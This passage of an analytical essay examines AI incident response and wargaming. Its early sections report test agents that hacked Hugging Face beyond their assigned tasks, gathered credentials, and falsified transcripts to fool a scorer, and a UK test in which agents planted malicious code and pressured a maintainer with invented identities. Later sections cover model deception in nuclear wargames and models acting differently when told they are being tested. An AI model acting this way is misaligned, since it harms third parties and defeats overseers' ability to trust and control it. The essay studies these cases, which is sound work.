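Twenty-two days passed between the alert of 27 June and the decision to stop the tests on 19 July. Stopping the June run would not necessarily have prevented the attack, which came from later runs, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, though colleagues had seen an agent use it in May.

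Something similar happened at Hugging Face. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, several security tools produced warnings, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them while the attack was running. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

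Most of the delay therefore came before anyone believed there was a crisis. Exercises usually skip this period because the facilitator opens by announcing that something has gone badly wrong. They are better suited to studying delays caused by argument and bargaining, and there was very little of that in July. OpenAI received the alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

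Even that was slow compared with the agents. In that time they gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. At Hugging Face they had gone from one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The company reconstructed 7,677 actions that the agents took on 11 July alone, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 640 more actions during a two-hour meeting of the kind RAND simulates.

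Shutting the models down took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the model family, stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. That version saw little use, and OpenAI may not have searched as urgently as a company would if its AI were spreading. Still, OpenAI needed ten days to find every version in use, even with full authority over its own computers. Two governments that had to inspect each other's data centres would probably need much longer, so the few months that a joint shutdown took in Krueger's Washington game do not seem absurd.

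In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had much the same problem as the European officials who lacked an agreed threshold for a crisis. The company now plans severity levels that trigger set responses, clearer rules on who may pause a system, and software that ends a test if staff do not answer an alert quickly. Automatic shutdown suits a test, where a false alarm wastes some research time, but it would be much harder to accept for an AI that runs a hospital's records.

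OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate itself, after it knew what to look for.

### What rivals and governments did

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Because GLM-5.2 is Chinese, Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, treats the case as an example of how closely the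 US and Chinese AI industries are connected.

The defenders' use of GLM-5.2 supports Krueger's argument against unplugging every AI after an escape, though it was not a coalition, because nobody in China decided to help. GLM-5.2 came from a different developer than the attacking agents, so the defenders could trust it not to side with the attacker once they knew whose agents they were fighting. On 16 July they did not know that, and GLM-5.2 could in principle have been the model behind the attack.

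Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives had pressed OpenAI to explain what had happened. The full technical report came out 36 days after the first announcement. OpenAI names its lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the maker of the exploited software in its account of the initial response, but mentions no help from any rival laboratory. The attack was over by the time outsiders knew that OpenAI was responsible, so rivals could do little except ask questions.

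Just before Hugging Face's disclosure, the US government announced a group for sharing information about software flaws found by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Reuters' sources said the FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed its agents' part in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios received a briefing after OpenAI's announcement. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, according to Ted Lieu's office. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and criticised its apparent failure to detect the attack as it happened.

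OpenAI's chronology of key events lists no contact with any government, so it is unclear when American officials learned that the attacker was an American company's test, whether any of them suspected a foreign state before then, or whether Washington said anything to Beijing. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by a policy institute, notes that policymakers depend on voluntary disclosure to learn about the incident. It suggests that Congress ask whether OpenAI had rules on when to notify others and whether it followed them. Some incidents may never become public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

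Three US agencies, including CISA, have since listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. The practices are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*), so a company in OpenAI's position could still decide whom to tell.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

One can reasonably object to calling these agents rogue, because OpenAI had given them hacking tasks and they were trying to pass. In its first statement, the company described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. On this view, a badly designed test and weak security caused the failure, rather than any pursuit of freedom or power. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a related opinion among security experts that established controls can largely manage the risks from such models.

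However, "pursuing assigned tasks" describes how the agents started better than what they ended up doing. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was not part of their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. The attack did not help with the test. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it.

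Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the attack should be treated as a warning about loss of control because no human was involved, nobody intended it, and it did real harm. Responders face the same problem whatever the agents' goals are. Without knowing those goals, Hugging Face had to cut off access, replace credentials and work out what the intruder had touched.

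The motive matters more for what happens next. An agent seeking a test score has little reason to continue after the test, while one seeking power would expect people to try to switch it off and would prepare for that. But the difference can be small. The agents studied how to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators relied on the same transcripts to work out what the agents had been doing.

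The July agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but they only partly fit the definition of a rogue AI, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could end their runs once it understood what they were doing. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, this looks like a "deviation". The attack provides real evidence about detection and attribution, but hardly any about whether rivals would form a coalition or keep an agreement, because OpenAI needed nobody's consent to stop its own agents.

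Having a single owner may not be typical either. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had misbehaved in its own cyber tests. The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, according to Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The institute changed its testing procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). A government body ran the test, two competing American companies made the models, and the target was a volunteer project or something like it. Even a small incident could therefore leave several parties to decide who should warn whom.

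## Games played by language models and mathematical models

Exercises with human players are too slow and expensive to repeat often. If one of the four Robot Insurgency groups had contacted Beijing earlier than the others, nobody could have said whether the briefing or the people were the reason. A computer can play the same game thousands of times with one condition changed. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65 per cent of games between language models ended in conflict, but only 42.5 per cent did when the players could communicate. Some researchers instead reduce the game to a few choices and payoffs, and work out mathematically what each side should do.

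*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 games about the sovereignty of Greenland, played by eight models under four conditions and in three languages. Repeating the game this often reduces random error enough to measure these models' habits quite precisely. But no people played the same game, so the results are weak evidence of how a Danish or American minister would behave.

### A language model as player and referee

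*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an early system in which a language model can take every role. A "control" model acts as the facilitator and describes the situation. Each player model receives the record of the game so far, a description of its character, and a question asking what it does in response. In a team, one player combines the members' answers into a joint decision. The control model then turns all the players' plans into a single account of what happened over the next month or year. Hogan and Brennen also instruct it to include unexpected consequences, because many important events in a real crisis are unplanned.

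In a test, the system ran HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. Participants draw a random incident, followed by a series of complications, and say how they would deal with each. A single model answered for the whole group. It finished in less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while people may need 20 minutes or more. The exercise was closer to a drill than a wargame because there was no opponent to bargain with.

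Hogan and Brennen's second game had two fictional countries in a dispute over a province. They gave each leader either a "dove" character, who would avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", who would accept war. They ran each combination 20 times. War broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 with one hawk and 14 with two hawks. Chance could easily explain the difference between two doves and one hawk, but not the difference between two doves and two hawks.

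The referee is a weak point in these games. Hogan and Brennen found that the control model, which acted as referee, sometimes repeated itself or invented plans that the players had never made. In a game about keeping agreements, an invented plan could make a government break a promise its player meant to keep. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a wargame designer's study of adjudication, used fixed scripts for the players' moves in an exercise refereed by AI. This is a sensible way to isolate the referee's effect, because any difference in outcomes between runs with identical moves comes from the referee.

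### Experts and simulated experts in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and simulated players the same crisis to see whether they behaved alike. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a standoff near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and a swarm of small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total. The game had eight versions, which varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate.

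OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game. All three are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the study is still a useful example of how to make the comparison. For each set-up, the researchers simulated 80 games, with ten teams of six for each of the eight versions. A single model wrote each team's entire discussion.

The difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose an action was not statistically significant for 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not closer to the experts. The comparison could have missed moderate differences because it included only 48 human teams.

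Experimenters care more about whether changing a condition affects models the same way it affects people. Like the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to changes in China's intentions but not to changes in the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training, so a researcher relying on it would have reported an effect that did not appear among the experts.

The models differed most from human players in how they reached decisions. Simulated team members made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that every member was a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change its actions. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices, even though the crisis was the same. RAND's players spent much of their time arguing about who was guilty, and a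 simulated committee that agrees at once would leave out most of what made those meetings informative.

Hogan and Brennen report that character did matter in their game. This may be because their hawks and doves had explicit goals, including whether to start a war, whereas a player described as a sociopath is given no goal for a standoff with China. It may also have mattered that each of their leaders was a separate player. If explicit goals explain the difference, somebody simulating Beijing should specify what the government wants instead of describing its temperament, but then the designer has supplied much of the answer.

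### Three newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. These models are newer than Lamparth's, but their makers have since replaced them. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and occasionally an accident replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. The opponent saw the more severe action but did not know it was an accident.

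All the games featured nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and in two other games an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing, and at most the models became less violent.

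GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight that had one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Still, it would be unwise to conclude that a model is cautious from games without a deadline alone.

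The models announced an action and then chose one separately, so the study can also measure how often the two matched. They matched about 70 per cent of the time. Claude's matched in 84 per cent of low-level actions, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. An opponent who trusted Claude because of its record on low-level actions would have been badly misled. A government considering a joint shutdown would face the same difficulty if its rival had so far kept only promises that were easy to keep.

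Language models escalate conflicts in some games but not in others. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found sudden and unpredictable escalation in games between invented nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

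League and Dawson ran only a few games of each kind, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they cannot say which difference mattered. Their result still makes the lack of concessions in Payne's games harder to interpret, because each of those games produced a winner, and a player who is trying to win has little reason to concede. A game about a rogue AI that scored the United States against China might prevent cooperation in the same way, regardless of the models' dispositions.

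*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war after being told that the researchers were testing their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits human values. This effect would be a particular problem in a simulation of a rogue AI, because a story about an AI escaping human control looks a lot like a safety test even if nobody says it is one.

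### No rogue AI at the table

Nearly all these games are about conflicts between states. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six fairly recent models the same reading and choices that students had received in four simulations, one about a wildfire and three about international tensions. No published simulation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have language models play rival governments with a rogue AI as a third party. The existing studies help us judge whether simulated players are credible, but they do not test whether rivals would form a coalition against an AI.

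Such a simulation would be fairly easy to build with a system like Snow Globe, and researchers could use it to compare thousands of games with and without a hotline. A language model might even play the rogue AI better than a person with half an hour to think. Simulating the two governments is harder, because if the same model plays Washington, Beijing and the rogue AI, all three may reason alike. The governments may then trust each other, or detect the AI's deception, more easily than real ones would. Researchers could at least swap different companies' models between the roles and discard any result that depended on which model played which role.

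### Whether officials should use the results

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is an organised argument, backed by evidence and open to checking by outsiders, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin is most concerned about open-ended games, in which a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game. The table lists the paper's five failure modes, each with an invented example from a game about a rogue AI.

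| Failure mode | How it might appear |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already oppose working with China cite a simulated failure as neutral evidence |
| Adjudication opacity | The referee rules that a shutdown came too late, and nobody can find out why |
| Role collapse | The players for Washington and Beijing both slip into the manner of a helpful assistant and agree at once |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | Both governments order ship inspections, and the referee's story turns them into a naval battle |
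| Failure of strategic imagination | The rogue AI tries only familiar tricks, so a weak defence looks adequate |

Some of these dangers resemble faults that researchers have already seen, such as the simulated experts' agreement with one another and the referee that invented plans. Matlin adds that ordinary benchmarks cannot show that a model is safe for this work. For now, the paper proposes using open-ended wargames to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. These games can reveal that an agent gives dangerous advice, though passing one does not show that an agent is safe.

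No audit would answer a more basic objection. In an essay for War on the Rocks (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie call it a category error to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming, because wargaming is a way to study how people think. Cohen (2026) makes a similar case in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, noting that people forget things, bear grudges and care about survival in ways that a model does not. Some of that is noise that an experimenter would want to remove, but a president's grudge against a rival leader could be the reason a real coalition fails, and a simulation without it would be too optimistic.

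League and Dawson defend the careful use of language models in wargames. They think AI will probably inform national security decisions anyway, so people need to learn how those decisions go under stress, and wargames are a good place to learn it. They also observe that most human wargames described as analytic use few runs and weak controls. The human exercises on rogue AI would probably also fall short on both counts, although their players can at least explain their decisions in a debrief.

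People mostly use models for part of a game. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes seminars that used them to speed up adjudication. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports a game in which human players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team. An engineer could check a simulated player's idea about where a rogue AI might hide, as with the jet fuel in Schelling's story, but nobody could check in the same way whether simulated Chinese governments refuse to share their logs as often as a real one would. Matlin's demand for a safety case seems hardest to meet for results of this second kind.

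### A race written as a game of payoffs

A mathematical model avoids unpredictable players by defining exactly what each side wants. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, is mutual sabotage.

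The payoffs below are invented to show how this works. In each cell, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| US sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and nothing from cooperation. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1, when they could have had 4 by cooperating. A promise to cooperate would not change this, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

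Root then adds the possibility that AGI produces "wonder weapons", that the game is repeated, and that one side strikes first. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, because in textbook theory it can support cooperation by allowing cheating to be punished later. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that each country cooperates until the other cheats and then sabotages for good. Cheating gains 1 now but loses 3 in every later round, so cooperation holds if the chance of another round is always at least 25 per cent. If a wonder weapon raises the reward for cheating from 5 to 20, that chance has to be at least 84 per cent. A breakthrough that decides the race may also leave no later round in which to punish cheating.

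Language models have behaved much as this theory predicts. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, every game with a finite number of rounds ended in conflict. As in Intelligence Rising, nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so if both sides know which round is last, they cheat in it. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The models kept the peace for 1.7 rounds on average before fighting, so they did not follow this reasoning fully.

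Cooperation can survive in Root's models if the countries share a danger that accumulates, whether from misuse of AI, its spread to others, or AI systems that do not do what their makers want. Suppose each country's sabotage causes an expected loss of *L* to both countries, because a hostile race leaves less time for safety work. Sabotage still gains a country 1 point whatever its rival does, but the country now also loses *L*. Mutual sabotage remains the equilibrium if *L* is less than 1, but if *L* is more than 1, each country does better by cooperating even if the other cheats.

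That result depends on each country's restraint making the world somewhat safer by itself. If one reckless country is enough to create the whole danger, a country whose rival is already sabotaging does not reduce the danger by holding back, and it still gains 1 point by sabotaging too. When *L* is above 1, the game then has two equilibria, one in which both countries cooperate and one in which both sabotage. Cooperation is stable only while each country expects the other to cooperate, and the same problem of trust would also arise with an AI that had already escaped human control.

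*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state, which seems to contradict Root's first result. Both conclusions can follow validly from different payoffs. The mathematics cannot determine whether *L* is above or below 1, and predictions of what governments will do depend on the value their leaders believe it has. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, even players on the same side disagreed about the danger.

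## Whether role-play predicts real decisions

Wargames about rogue AI are evidence about real governments only if people playing officials choose roughly what officials would. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this kind of assumption by having people act out disguised versions of real but ordinary disputes, then checking whether the players reached the same outcomes as the real parties. Avin and colleagues cite research from this group as evidence that role-play works, so it is part of the justification for the method behind Intelligence Rising.

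### Eight disguised disputes

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of forecasting decisions in six real conflicts. Everyone received the same description of a dispute, usually with the names changed, and the same list of possible decisions. The role-players, mostly university students, each took on a role, met the other side and tried to reach a decision, typically within about an hour, and that decision counted as the forecast. Other students read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely, a method Green calls unaided judgement. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and 21 sent back forecasts chosen from the same list.

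The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time. The game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, and the students using unaided judgement 28 per cent. Picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

Some game theorists objected that these conflicts did not suit their methods. Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds they had written about, and dropped one in which the two sides never met. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

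| Dispute | Picking at random | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telecoms company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
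| Managers decide whether to invest in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Syria and Iraq quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries (0.5⁸). The number of disputes matters more than the hundreds of individual forecasts, because the peculiarities of a dispute affect every forecast of it.

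Several role-plays together predicted decisions better than one. The role-players' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists. Green had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how often they expected each group to be right, and their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players.

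The Euphrates dispute is the only one between governments, and the only one that resembles an international crisis. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both were massing troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them together. In nine of ten role-plays, as in reality, Syria agreed to release more water. But six of the eight game theorists predicted this too, and so did half the students. The outcome was fairly easy to predict, and role-play had only a small advantage over asking an expert.

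### Acting a role and thinking about one

Most of the benefit of role-play seems to come from the two sides responding to each other. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position and predict what would happen, without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 per cent of the time and undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent by chance. Groups who acted out the same kinds of conflict were right 60 per cent of the time.

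This is a problem for exercises in which only one side has players. An official in RAND's Robot Insurgency has to imagine how Beijing would respond to an offer, as these students did, and their predictions were little better than guesses. A role-play may still predict how the official's own committee would behave, because its members do argue with one another.

In the dispute that Green later dropped, government regulators wanted the Upjohn Corporation to withdraw a drug called Panalba, as a panel of scientists had unanimously recommended. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) reports sessions in 12 countries in which people played the company's directors and nobody played the regulators. None of the 83 boards withdrew the drug, and 76 per cent chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn did. When 71 people answered as themselves, only 2 per cent said they would do the same. Meeting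 as a board mattered even more than having the role of director. In another researcher's version, 39 per cent of people who voted alone as directors would have removed the drug, but no board that met did.

The Panalba results make it easier to believe that real companies might behave like the teams in Intelligence Rising, none of which delayed its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns. In the Panalba role-play, ordinary people playing a company's board kept a dangerous drug on sale, as the real directors had done. The Intelligence Rising teams' choices may therefore reflect more than people enjoying a game.

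### Objections to the experiments

Armstrong himself points out that researchers may choose disputes with surprising outcomes, which would make experts look worse than they are. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), he checked whether role-play helped more in cases that people found hard to judge. Role-play cut errors by 48 per cent in the three easiest cases and 50 per cent in the three hardest. The similar reductions are mildly reassuring, but they provide little evidence about disputes that researchers didn't choose.

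The list of options also helped forecasters a good deal. For six of the eight disputes, Green wrote or adopted the list after the conflict had ended, so someone who knew the outcome had made sure the list included it. Even so, the scoring was not always clear-cut. Green asked five people to rate how well each option matched what had happened, and in three disputes, including the Euphrates, most thought no option matched completely.

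Only one of the events was forecast before it happened. In 1982 Armstrong used role-play to predict whether American football players would strike. Of the role-play forecasts, 60 per cent were for a strike, compared with 27 per cent of the forecasts from people giving opinions. A newspaper printed the prediction in July, well before the strike began. Forecasting in advance is the fairest kind of test, but there were only ten role-play forecasts, and one strike is not enough to show that 60 per cent was the right probability.

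The researchers were not neutral either. Armstrong had been running role-play experiments since the 1970s and supplied much of the data. He thought reviewers would reject Green's first paper because its results were unwelcome, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to substantive objections. Armstrong disclosed this and argued that most of the design's biases favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and had their names attached to the results. He also asked for somebody who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

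Another critic, Gary Bolton, argued that designing a role-play already requires game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's summary of the debate. Whoever writes the briefing has to decide who the parties are, what they want and what they can do. The designer can ask the parties in a pay dispute, but has to make up the AI's aims and abilities in a rogue-AI exercise, and those assumptions may determine much of the result.

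### From a pay dispute to an escaped AI

Green's students had never run a steel company, but they had all haggled, sulked and given way, whereas none would have had experience of an AI copying itself between data centres. Armstrong thinks role-play is especially useful when large changes are expected, because experts' experience no longer helps them. Even if that is right, role-play could keep beating expert opinion while both become less accurate.

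AI exercises also involve many decisions. Suppose that role-players correctly predict each decision 62 per cent of the time, and that a scenario has five decisions, each of which has to be right for the next to make sense. If the errors are independent, the whole sequence will be right about 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵). A four-hour game that runs from a stolen model to a world war contains far more than five decisions.

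The number of parties matters too. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University played delegates from every state in mock conventions to choose the presidential candidate of the party out of office. By 1984 they had picked the right candidate in 13 of 18 conventions. In the 12 contests that opinion polls also covered, the polls and the students each got eight right. Armstrong concludes that role-play had no advantage over surveys when so many groups were involved. A response to a rogue AI might also involve many groups, including two governments, several companies, dozens of allies and the AI.

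Finally, nobody in Green's experiments had to judge the consequences of the players' actions. The forecast was whatever the players decided, such as settling on a pay offer or going on strike. In an AI exercise, a facilitator also has to decide whether the shutdown worked or the AI persuaded the president. At best, Green's results suggest that players respond realistically to these rulings, but they are not evidence that the rulings are realistic or that a person can accurately portray something much cleverer than people.

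### What a wargame can establish

Professional wargamers usually claim less for their games than Armstrong does for role-play. Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes the knowledge that games produce as "indicative" in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. A game can indicate what might happen and how one event might lead to another, but someone has to judge whether those indications apply outside the game. Rubel also thought it quite possible for games to produce "valid-looking garbage".

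Rubel argues that if a game follows fixed rules that represent reality well, one can work back from the result to its causes. But umpires often have to bring the game to a particular point by a particular time, so they may decide what must happen and then work out how the players' moves could have caused it. He thinks such games are good for finding defects in plans but cannot show who would win. Most rogue-AI exercises have umpires of this kind or a fixed script, so a run that ends in human defeat is poor evidence that humans would lose. A run in which players discover that nobody has the authority to close a data centre is much better evidence that the authority is missing, because someone can check the law afterwards.

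A game can also go wrong in a part that its organisers were not studying. In 2000 the Naval War College's Global War Game tested whether networked commanders could make decisions faster. A small group played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, quickly approved aggressive action. The commanders struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the official report praised the speed of command. Rubel, who was watching, thought the unrealistic leadership group had made this conclusion worthless. An AI exercise could go wrong in a similar way if the facilitator let two governments agree on a shutdown in five minutes and the report then praised the technical plan for carrying it out.

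Rubel also warns against counting how often something happens across games. The same type of ship may be sunk in two games, but in one of them the umpires may have sunk it to see how the players reported the loss. He describes a military organisation that gave more weight to findings that came up more often. The same senior experts kept attending and making the same comments, so their opinions looked like repeated discoveries. This is a real risk for AI exercises because the community that plays them is small.

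Political scientists have been more willing to count the results of wargames. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend wargames for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe. They emphasise ecological validity, which is how closely a study's conditions resemble those it is meant to represent. A committee arguing under time pressure is more like a crisis meeting than a questionnaire is. They also suggest using the records of old games, which is a good reason for organisers of AI games to keep full transcripts.

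According to *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021), people who run wargames have often resisted social science methods. The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Rubel objects to pooling games that different people designed for different purposes, but accepts that simple games run many times can produce proper statistics. The main drawback of experimental control is that it makes games less realistic. An organiser who wants 40 comparable runs will probably have to shorten the game, limit the players' options and do without cabinet members.

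Using novices instead of experts in role-plays may not matter much. A 1977 review of political role-plays, which Armstrong cites, found similar results with both. In Green's steel dispute, eight groups gave natural leaders and people good with numbers the roles that suited them, and five of those groups reached the real decision. So did five of the nine groups with roles assigned at random. With so few groups, an important difference could easily go undetected. On the separate question of whether experts predict better without role-play, Green compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* and found the experts little better.

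Students can probably stand in for ministers in testing whether frightened people accept a bargain, but they are much less useful for finding out what a ministry can do. Rubel mentions a state emergency agency that learned in a game that federal disaster help would not come unless it asked formally, which students would not have discovered.

### Vietnam in 1964 and pandemic flu in 2019

The Sigma games are perhaps the best-known case of a wargame whose results leaders should have taken seriously. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held two, in April and September 1964, on what would happen if the United States put military pressure on North Vietnam. Players in the September game included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

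According to Armstrong, who relies on the journalist David Halberstam, the players found that limited bombing would fail to achieve American aims. They found that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, but that on the whole any bombing was worse than none. President Johnson chose limited bombing anyway. Sustained raids began in March 1965, the first American combat troops landed the same month, and North Vietnam did not give in.

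The game was right that limited bombing would fail. Its other two findings can't be checked, because the United States tried only one of the three strategies. The players also looked only at the start of a war that lasted until 1975, so they could not show how it would end. And some officials and intelligence analysts doubted the bombing plan in 1964 without relying on the game. Sigma shows that powerful people may ignore a correct warning from a game, even when some of them played in it.

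The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a rehearsal with a set scenario, between January and August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of flu back from China, and planners projected that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge and did not have enough money for the response. States had trouble requesting supplies, and the country could not make enough masks, ventilators and other equipment.

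Most of those problems recurred within months. However, the scenario involved flu, and COVID-19 comes from a coronavirus, so the flu drugs in the national stockpile were no use against it. Laboratories already knew how to test for flu, so participants had little reason to prepare for a faulty test like the one that delayed the American response in February 2020. COVID-19 deaths in the United States passed the exercise's figure of 586,000 by the middle of 2021, but the planners had set that figure, so the participants did not predict it.

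Hardly anyone acted on the findings in time. President Trump signed an order on modernising flu vaccines in September 2019, but hospitals still ran short of masks the next spring. Officials had little time to respond, because the department finished its report in January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case, and building a mask factory takes more than a few weeks.

Sigma and Crimson Contagion are weak evidence that exercises predict crises and leaders ignore them, because people remember these two exercises only because the disasters happened. If governments hold 40 large exercises on different disasters, and each has a 5 per cent chance of resembling a real crisis soon afterwards, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will look prophetic (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), even if none of the organisers has special foresight. The mock conventions are a better guide than either case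 because their record includes the five misses.

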